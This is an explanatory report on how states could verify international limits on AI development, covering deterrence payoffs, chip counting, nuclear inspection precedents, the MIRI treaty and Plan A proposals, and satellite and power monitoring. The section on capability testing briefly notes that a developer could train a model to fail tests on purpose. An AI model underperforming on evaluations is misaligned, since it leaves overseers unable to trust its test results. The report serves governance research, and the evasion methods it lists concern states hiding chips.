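# Verifying International Limits on AI Development, and the Role of Weaker AI in Doing It

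## Why limits on AI development need outside checking

International limits on AI development are agreements between states to restrict some of the work that produces more capable AI systems, such as the largest training runs or the building of new data centres. Their proponents fear an arms race, large accidents and systems that escape human control. A state that joins gives something up and wants to know that the other members are giving up the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance.

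Much of the recent work on verification concerns the United States and China, which do not trust each other. Because of this distrust, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put verification at the centre of their draft treaty. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to let the two governments cooperate on a wider range of risks.

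*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. *Training* changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce answers. The *prover* is the party being checked, which owns or operates the data centre. The *verifier* is the party that checks it, such as a rival state or an international body. In an agreement between two powers, each is both prover and verifier.

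### The trust problem

Even if two governments would both prefer a joint pause to a race, each has a reason to keep developing AI in secret. If the other side keeps its word, continuing gains a lead; if the other side is cheating too, stopping alone would be worse than continuing. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns payoffs to it to test proposals such as Plan A, a suggested US-China slowdown. The table shows the payoff to one country. The rows without detection are Gan's. The rows with detection apply Gan's numbers to a case where each side has a 40% chance of exposing the other's secret advance in time to respond.

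| Chance of exposing a secret advance in time | Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| None | Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | Pause | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 40% | Advance | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose two countries each value survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and they split control equally unless one advances undetected while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. With no means of detection, advancing gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up with 1.0.

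If a country is caught cheating, its rival restarts its own programme, and the cheating country's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, the same as in an open race. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating on a compliant rival is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*). At a *p* of about 32%, this equals 2.5, the payoff when both countries pause. Above that level, a country that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too.

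The table leaves out the burden of monitoring. Under Gan's formula, with twelve months to respond, monitoring with a 40% chance of detection lowers each country's payoff by about 1.15. That leaves 1.35 from a joint pause, still more than a race would bring. But the largest reduction either country would accept gives only about a 49% chance of detection. A government that regarded one undetected breakout as fatal would find this far too low and would need much less burdensome monitoring before it signed.

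Gan's values are illustrations rather than estimates, so the 32% is not a forecast. The conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, which is plausible but open to dispute. A government that thought the risk of catastrophe was small would see little gain in pausing. Racing also remains the best response to a rival who races, however good the detection, so inspectors can make an agreement possible but can't guarantee one.

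In the past, states have demanded more assurance when they thought a hidden violation could do them more harm. Harack and colleagues point out that governments held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators had solved the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If governments come to see advanced AI as decisive for their security, they will probably demand more assurance than the chemical negotiators did.

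### Monitoring, verification, enforcement and trust

Discussions of AI treaties often confuse monitoring, verification, enforcement and trust. *Monitoring* is collecting information, through cameras, seals, chip counts or network records. *Verification* in the narrow sense is judging from that information whether a party has complied, though Harack and colleagues use the word for both the monitoring and the judgement. *Enforcement* is what states do about a violation, such as imposing sanctions or restarting their own programmes. *Trust* is the willingness to rely on the other side beyond what the evidence shows. Gan notes that an American assessment of START, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

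Some trust is always necessary, even with verification. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," US secretary of state George Shultz told senators in 1988, as quoted by Harack and colleagues. Verification also helps honest states by letting them show that they comply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists building confidence in this way alongside detecting and deterring violations.

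Events in Iran in 2025 show that a monitoring agency can know what it is unable to verify and still lack the power to enforce access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, lost most of its access there after military attacks in June. The IAEA (2025) reported that by early September Iran had sent no accounts of its nuclear material since the attacks, and warned that the longer it could not check the stocks, the less assurance it could give about them. In November the IAEA director general told the agency's board that inspectors were back in almost all the unaffected facilities, but that Iran had still not reported on the damaged ones.

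Enforcement affects whether states sign an agreement at all. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement's stability depends on how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the AI race. If that gain is large, an agreement with verification but no enforcement can become unstable and dangerous, because the other states may be too far behind by the time they learn of the breach.

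### Why monitor chips

The most direct check would be to measure how dangerous an AI model is, but nobody can yet do this reliably. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because techniques for reading a model's inner workings remain inadequate. Proposals therefore focus on the data, algorithms and compute used to build a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for focusing on compute.

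AI developers cannot do without compute. The amount used for the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN board's figures. Large amounts are also hard to hide, because thousands of chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023. Some sites could still be hidden underground or inside other industrial plants.

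Chips can also be counted. A verifier who knows how many chips a country has, and of what kind, can calculate the most computation it could have used for training since the last inspection. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs up to about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues, in a cost estimate, expect a training run to achieve 30% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), a reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take 100,000 H100s about 39 days, or 10,000 of them more than a year.

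Finally, few firms make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN board, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This advantage may not last, since export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

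An algorithm is a method, usually written as code, and a trained model's weights are a file of numbers. Both are harder to control than chips because anyone who has them can copy them easily, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip can do only so much work in a day, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Weights are also hard to control because running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it. Once a model has leaked, people can run it on too little hardware for any inspector to notice, which is a strong reason to check training before the weights exist.

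The case for focusing on chips is weaker for small, specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the executive order's threshold. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit on FLOP permits more capable models each year.

### What nuclear inspectors have done

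Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate an entire category of missiles and, for the first time, to let each other's inspectors onto their territory to check an arms agreement. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk was especially hard to check because it had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage and travelled in similar canisters and railcars.

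The negotiators agreed to monitor the factory gates. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States could station up to 30 resident inspectors at Votkinsk, day and night, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors at both sites patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, the Americans weighed and measured every departing railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and used an imaging device to measure the length and diameter of its contents. The second stage of the banned SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, while that of the permitted SS-25 was 3.07 metres. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look into its open canister.

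The imaging device, CargoScan, itself caused friction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it went into service only after the two sides had agreed on technical and operational changes to meet Soviet concerns. States are suspicious of verification equipment that a rival places on their soil, and rivals have yet to build electronics for AI verification that both would trust.

The treaty remained in force after the 13 years of gate-watching ended, but it eventually collapsed. American officials raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security. The United States withdrew in 2019.

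The IAEA works on a much larger scale. The agency uses safeguards to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied them in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 locations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares what a state declares, what inspectors collect, and what analysts find elsewhere, for instance in news reports and scientific papers. Each facility files a list of all its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location of every item. Analysts then check whether what the facility held before, plus arrivals and minus departures, matches what inspectors find. A gap may mean loss or diversion. In some cases inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, or with as little as two hours' notice, according to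 World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

Krawec's counterpart for AI is a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, down to the memory and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. Whether an AI agreement would need such a body depends partly on how many states sign it. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms-control treaties. They found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time.

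### Where the comparison with AI fails

These cases offer many lessons for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that nuclear arms control and AI governance both involve well-resourced adversaries, sensitive information and nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. But the method at Votkinsk worked because the forbidden item was a large object that had to leave by rail. The owner of a trained model can send it over a cable or use it without moving it, and guards at the data centre's gate would not see either happen.

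Copying also makes a single failure more serious. Sastry and colleagues observe that knowing how to build a nuclear weapon has seldom been enough to get one, because the material is so hard to produce. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, however, skips the expensive stage of training it. Chips also emit no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them at a port as they might detect uranium.

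The hardest difference is that the same chips serve permitted and forbidden uses. An SS-20 missile was a violation wherever an inspector found it, but a cluster of AI chips may be training a medical model one week and a cyberweapon the next, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, and the building looks the same from outside. The verifier therefore needs both an inventory of the chips and evidence of what they computed, and that evidence lies among the prover's commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they occur.

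Anyone who seriously proposes a limit on AI therefore has to answer three questions. What can a verifier check about a rival's chips and the work they do, without learning the rival's secrets? Which parts of the checking could AI systems do, and could a weaker AI reliably check a stronger one? And when must the verification system be ready, if AI systems may one day make agreements that no human can check?

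## Turning a limit into claims that can be checked

Preventing "runaway AI research", in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow, is a political aim that an inspector cannot check directly in a data centre. Negotiators first have to turn it into a rule about what developers may do. Operators then have to make claims about particular machines, and both sides have to agree on a test that each claim can pass or fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works in this direction, starting from three example policy goals.

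### A worked example

Suppose the negotiators reason that AI research cannot accelerate out of control if no one trains new models. They agree that data centres may run finished models from an agreed list but may not train any. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s then declares that, during March, its chips ran only inference on the listed models, using approved software, and were otherwise idle.

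The declaration is self-reporting, which rules in the EU, the United States and China already require of AI developers in some form. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks, so outsiders also need a way to test the declaration.

The operator records the model, input and output of every job and gives the verifier a *hash commitment*, a short fingerprint of the record that hides its contents but would expose any later change. The verifier then picks some records at random and has a machine it trusts rerun those jobs with the listed model. It also adds up the computation in all the recorded jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done in a month. The building fails the check if a rerun gives a different output, or if more computation is unaccounted for than the two sides agreed to tolerate.

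That tolerance is hard to set because even a small share of a large cluster's output is a lot of computation. Running at 30% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days. A tolerance of 1% would let the operator hide 7.7 × 10²² operations a month, or about 10²⁴ in thirteen months, which is enough for a training run that the strictest current proposal would ban.

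A building can also pass the test while the work done in it defeats the limit's aim. People might use an approved model for the whole of March to design better training methods for use elsewhere. To prevent this, negotiators would need another rule about what people may use approved models for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that a verifier may prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train and still not know whether the limit addresses the danger.

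Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks. Two test the operator's declarations: whether its models and their outputs were produced as it says, and whether those models, data and code have the required properties. The other two look for what it left out, either unreported work at known data centres or hidden data centres. The March test deals with the origin of the outputs and with unreported work in one building. Somebody still has to decide which models belong on the list and look for other buildings.

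### The MIRI agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt, possibly for decades, to progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty, the *MIRI agreement* (after their institute's initials), sorts training runs by size.

| Total computation | Rule |
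|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, written approval, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The last row also covers any training of models that existed before the treaty. These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose cautious figures because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

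The exact numbers are guesses, but any number is easier to enforce than a word such as "dangerous", which two governments can interpret differently. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit on computation also needs a counting rule, because chips can calculate in several number formats. The proposed AI treaty counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in the format used, whichever is higher.

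A developer planning a run in the middle band must show the treaty's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing before it starts, and they check that the code uses only whitelisted methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text with the same thresholds, gives the decision to an international agency instead. Under that draft, a run may go ahead if the agency has neither answered nor asked for more time within 30 days. This would spare developers long delays, but an overstretched agency could allow a run by default without reviewing it.

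To make the thresholds enforceable, the treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about 24 days but need more than six years to reach 10²⁴. A small owner working alone is therefore little threat. Because many working together could be a larger threat, the treaty counts chips that share a fast network or a workload as a single cluster.

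The treaty also restricts research, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could match after a little over four years what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieved when the treaty began. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. The restrictions in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* cover work on better training methods, training spread across many sites or consumer machines, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips.

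Chip records are little help in verifying the research ban, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper or test it on a few processors. The treaty therefore relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. But knowing where a researcher works is much weaker evidence than knowing what a chip computed, and a determined state could evade the research ban more easily than any other part of the treaty.

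### Plan A

Plan A would let AI development continue, but more slowly and under joint control. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. They then move nearly all existing chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that all new training stops while they negotiate the next stage. From the early 2030s, companies train new models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when systems are about as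 able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Plan A treats research almost the opposite way from the MIRI agreement. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but not to the weights, because a secret project could use them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that this openness applies to the data centres that train frontier models, while those serving customers stay private.

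This changes the monitor's work. Under the MIRI agreement, an inspector compares a developer's code with a whitelist, and a monitored run may use only what is on it. Under Plan A, developers may use a new method until someone notices a danger in it and persuades both governments to ban it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that transparency helps regulators write more nuanced rules, because they can see what they are regulating. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* makes a similar case in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The monitor must also make sure that no one is secretly training AI in the private data centres, which requires a test like the one in the March example.

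Plan A is vague about how the two sides would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on *continual learning*, which would let a model pick up new skills after its release. Chinese regulators find it acceptable but American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents argue until they agree on a ban. A review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that states sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by bargaining power. Plan A would also leave each side able to destroy the other's computing power, and the review argues that states would be unlikely to accept this without first knowing how disputes would be settled. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present race, and invited better proposals.

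The missing procedure also affects verification, because an inspector can report that a company uses continual learning but can't call it a violation until the governments decide that it is one. The MIRI agreement has a clearer procedure, in which the United States and China can each veto any decision. If they disagree, the rules stay the same. That suits a treaty meant to stop development, but it would stall one meant to raise a ceiling every year or so.

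### Narrower rules

Governments could also leave most training unregulated and instead regulate particular uses or require particular tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test each new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and prove with further tests that it had done so, before releasing the model widely.

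Such a rule is less demanding for developers, but checking it isn't simple. The verifier has to know that the developer releases the same model it submitted for testing, since a developer could submit a harmless version and sell another. To check this, the verifier could compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with records from the data centres that serve customers. Checking a ban on a particular use, such as cyberattacks, is more intrusive, because the verifier or its software has to examine what people asked the model to do.

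Rules of this kind could also target automated AI research directly. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that frontier companies publish information about the trends and risks in automating their own research. Without this information, governments would have little basis for setting a threshold.

Harack and colleagues conclude that many international agreements on AI can be verified without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some of these agreements, but others would need large investments in new monitoring equipment.

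### Why totals are not enough

A data centre can most easily report the total number of operations its chips performed, but that total is of little use in determining whether it broke a rule. In a month, 10,000 H100s can perform 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That could be seven training runs that the MIRI agreement bans, several hundred that it leaves unmonitored, or a month of answering customers' questions.

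A developer could also split one large run into ten smaller ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Each would look small on its own. If the record of every job includes fingerprints of the weights at the start and the end, a verifier can see that the ten runs form a chain and add them together.

One set of detailed records can also support several rules. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that can identify every pass of data through a model. A verifier could use the same evidence to check whether a data centre was training, whether it ran only approved models, and whether it ran them for permitted purposes. If the agreement changed, the two governments could keep the equipment and apply a different test. Totals remain useful as a cross-check, because a cheat can leave a job out of the records, and only a comparison with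 the chips' capacity would show that something was missing.

But detailed records contain what companies and armies want to hide. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can check and withhold everything else, including weights, training data and customer data. The verifier in the March example needs to learn only whether the building passed or failed. Engineers have only partly solved the problem of building equipment that can determine this without leaking anything else.

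### Why capability is harder to limit than compute

A limit on capabilities is closer to what governments care about than a limit on FLOP, but it is much harder to verify. A developer can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, and an inspector can stop the run when it reaches the limit. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be dangerous. Scher and colleagues stress that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

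Capability tests also give better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that designs a working cyberweapon shows that it has the ability, but a model may fail because the examiners gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time to reason, or because its developer trained it to fail. A prover who wants a low score can usually get one, but hiding a large training run is harder because the prover has to account for thousands of busy chips.

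A result may also stop being valid over time. If a model can learn on the job, as in the continual-learning dispute, its score on the day of the test is weak evidence of what it can do a year later. And experts may disagree about what a result means. The critical review of Plan A contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a launch and each side knows that the other can see it.

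The same FLOP limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so a rising ceiling like Plan A's would probably need both a compute limit that inspectors can enforce and capability tests that governments can use to decide when to change it.

### Layers of evidence

No single verification method is reliable enough to support an agreement between rivals. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

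| Layer | What it could show alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What each chip ran, with the smallest margin of error | One side may not trust the other's chips; insecure ones may need replacing |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs add up to the energy and time used | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
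| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about, including hidden sites | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret projects, without the other side's consent | Hard to show to third parties |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start soon, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that picks its staff carefully. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Taps and power meters can only monitor buildings where someone has installed them, so each layer also needs a separate method of finding hidden chips.

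In a November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues distinguish three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The six layers fit this division fairly well. Interviews and whistleblower programmes fit best under oversight, since they depend on people reporting what they know. Secure chips, taps and sensors are infrastructure. Proof would include cryptographic evidence that a given model produced a given output, which the other side can check without trusting whoever supplies it.

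In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong makes the case for the last of these from the Chinese side. Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, but proofs for large models still require far more computation than running them. Shih and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that the two countries have not yet identified arrangements both would accept.

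### How likely detection has to be

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet for a government that can only benefit if it stays hidden. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, such a government is deterred when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

Here *C* includes the lost gain as well as any penalty. With Gan's payoffs, from the discussion of the trust problem, a secret advance gains 0.7 over a joint pause and discovery lowers the payoff by 2.2, so the formula gives the 32% threshold found earlier.

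If a government values a secret training run at $20 billion and expects exposure to cost it $100 billion (the lost gain, plus $80 billion in sanctions, lost chip supplies and harm from a rival's renewed programme), the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter it. One layer of verification with a 10% chance of detecting the run is too weak, because the expected cost is only $10 billion. Three independent layers of 10% each have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which raises the expected cost to about $27 billion, more than the run is worth. The combined chance is lower if the layers share a weakness. For example, both whistleblowers and interviewers would be less likely to expose a project that involved only a few loyal people.

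False alarms weaken deterrence too. If an honest state has a 10% chance of being falsely accused and would face the same $80 billion in penalties as a guilty one, staying honest already has an expected cost of $8 billion. Cheating adds only about $19 billion to that, less than the $20 billion gain, so cheating is profitable again. A test that often fails innocent data centres can therefore encourage cheating, which is one reason to settle the tolerances before signing.

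Better monitoring stops helping if the other states discover the project too late to take away the gain. If the same government expected to keep a decisive lead worth $150 billion after being caught, even the certainty of being caught would not deter it, because the penalties come to only $80 billion. The other states would have to raise the penalties or discover the project earlier.

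## Locating and counting the chips

Inspectors could account for every operation in the March data centre and still know nothing about a second one a few miles away. A verifier therefore needs a list of a country's chips and their locations, and a way to detect chips missing from that list.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs, and suggests how a state might evade each.

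| Method | What it requires | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | No permission | Build underground; pump the heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | No permission | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | No permission | Mask the power use; build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | No permission | Make chips at home; use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | No permission | Buy through shell companies |
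| Data-centre inspections | Access | Conceal hardware; alter the logs |
| Chip-plant inspections | Access | Conceal production lines |
| Inspections of AI developers | Access | Conceal code; use an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Special hardware | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| Reports by chips on their own workload | Special hardware | Alter the chip's built-in software; spread out the training |

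Scher and Thiergart later argued that verifiers should follow chips from the factory rather than search for data centres, because a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Researchers have since estimated how many chips cannot be traced through sales records, how many have been smuggled, and how many a government could withhold from an inventory.

### Building the inventory

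The inventory starts with a declaration in which each government lists its data centres, their owners, and the model and serial number of every AI chip inside. Inspectors can compare the declaration with other evidence, but it leaves out whatever the government wants to hide. It still has legal value, because any unlisted chip found later is a violation, whatever its use.

The verifier then turns to records that the other government did not write. Chip designers, factories and server makers know how many chips they made and who bought them. The verifier can calculate how many chips are missing by subtracting the declared, exported and scrapped chips from the total delivered to the country. Inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips too, because a government could report working ones as broken.

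A few owners hold most chips, which makes the chips easier to locate and count. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can link 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million chips made so far to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Governments that could demand the companies' books should be able to reduce this number further.

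Sales records are least reliable after the first sale. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. Smuggling has left a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An *H100-equivalent* is the amount of computing power that matches one H100 chip. The smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute by this estimate, and an inventory based only on legal imports and domestic production would have missed all of them.

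Inspectors at chip plants can stop the gap from growing by counting finished chips and recording where each one goes. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, and compare that with its reported output. Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors would do this work together, and the plants would ship only to licensed customers. Plant inspections don't account for chips sold before the inspectors arrived or chips made at plants that a government has kept secret.

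At the data centres, inspectors compare serial numbers with the declaration. They can then put numbered seals on the racks, as IAEA inspectors do on nuclear material, so that removing a chip between visits would leave a trace. Baker and colleagues also propose security cameras and checks for hidden rooms during construction. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay in place and in private hands, but would discourage owners from mixing AI chips with other kinds, because mixing makes the AI chips harder to count.

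A count can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none did.

### Chips that report their own location

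Seals and visits require access to every building. A chip that could prove its location would let the verifier check remotely and more often. MIRI's *Summary* describes a method in which several servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and timings from several servers can narrow down the region.

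The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. The weak point is the chip's key, because someone who extracts it can put it in another device near the servers and move the real chip elsewhere. MIRI warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this, and a rival state would be such an attacker. The method also shows only which region a chip is in, not which building, and millions of existing chips would need new hardware or software to use it.

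Location checks are better suited to catching smugglers. The US think tank CNAS (2025) proposed requiring owners outside the United States, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips are not in China. A dealer with a few hundred servers probably could not extract keys from chips, and if a chip stopped replying, investigators would at least know which sale to examine.

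### Searching without permission

Satellite imagery has become the best-developed method that needs no consent. Analysts at Epoch AI, a research group, find a site through news, permits and company statements, then estimate its power by measuring the chillers and cooling towers in aerial images. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times the maximum power its computers can draw. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. In November the group estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, so outsiders can judge the size of at least some Chinese sites.

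The estimates are rough. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's analysts as saying that the true cooling capacity can be twice or half what their model gives. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site that appears to use 100 megawatts could have anywhere from 33,000 to 133,000 chips. The analysts also expect to miss some obscure sites below 100 megawatts, even though nobody is trying very hard to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as one layer of independent evidence to use alongside existing lists of data centres.

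Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, the heat from the cooling systems and substations is clearly visible. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and mining machines give off heat just as AI chips do, so inspectors could use thermal images to choose which sites to examine but not to determine what the machines there are doing.

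Monitoring electricity use has a similar limit. Wasil and colleagues thought energy data might reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, many of which could conceal a smaller cluster. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers other places to hide chips, such as a factory that already uses a lot of power. It counts a site as a possible host if the site normally uses more than five times as much power as the hidden chips. A cluster of 20,000 chips needs about 30 megawatts, so its host would have to use more than 150 megawatts. A cluster of 2,000 chips needs about 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand sites are large enough to hide it.

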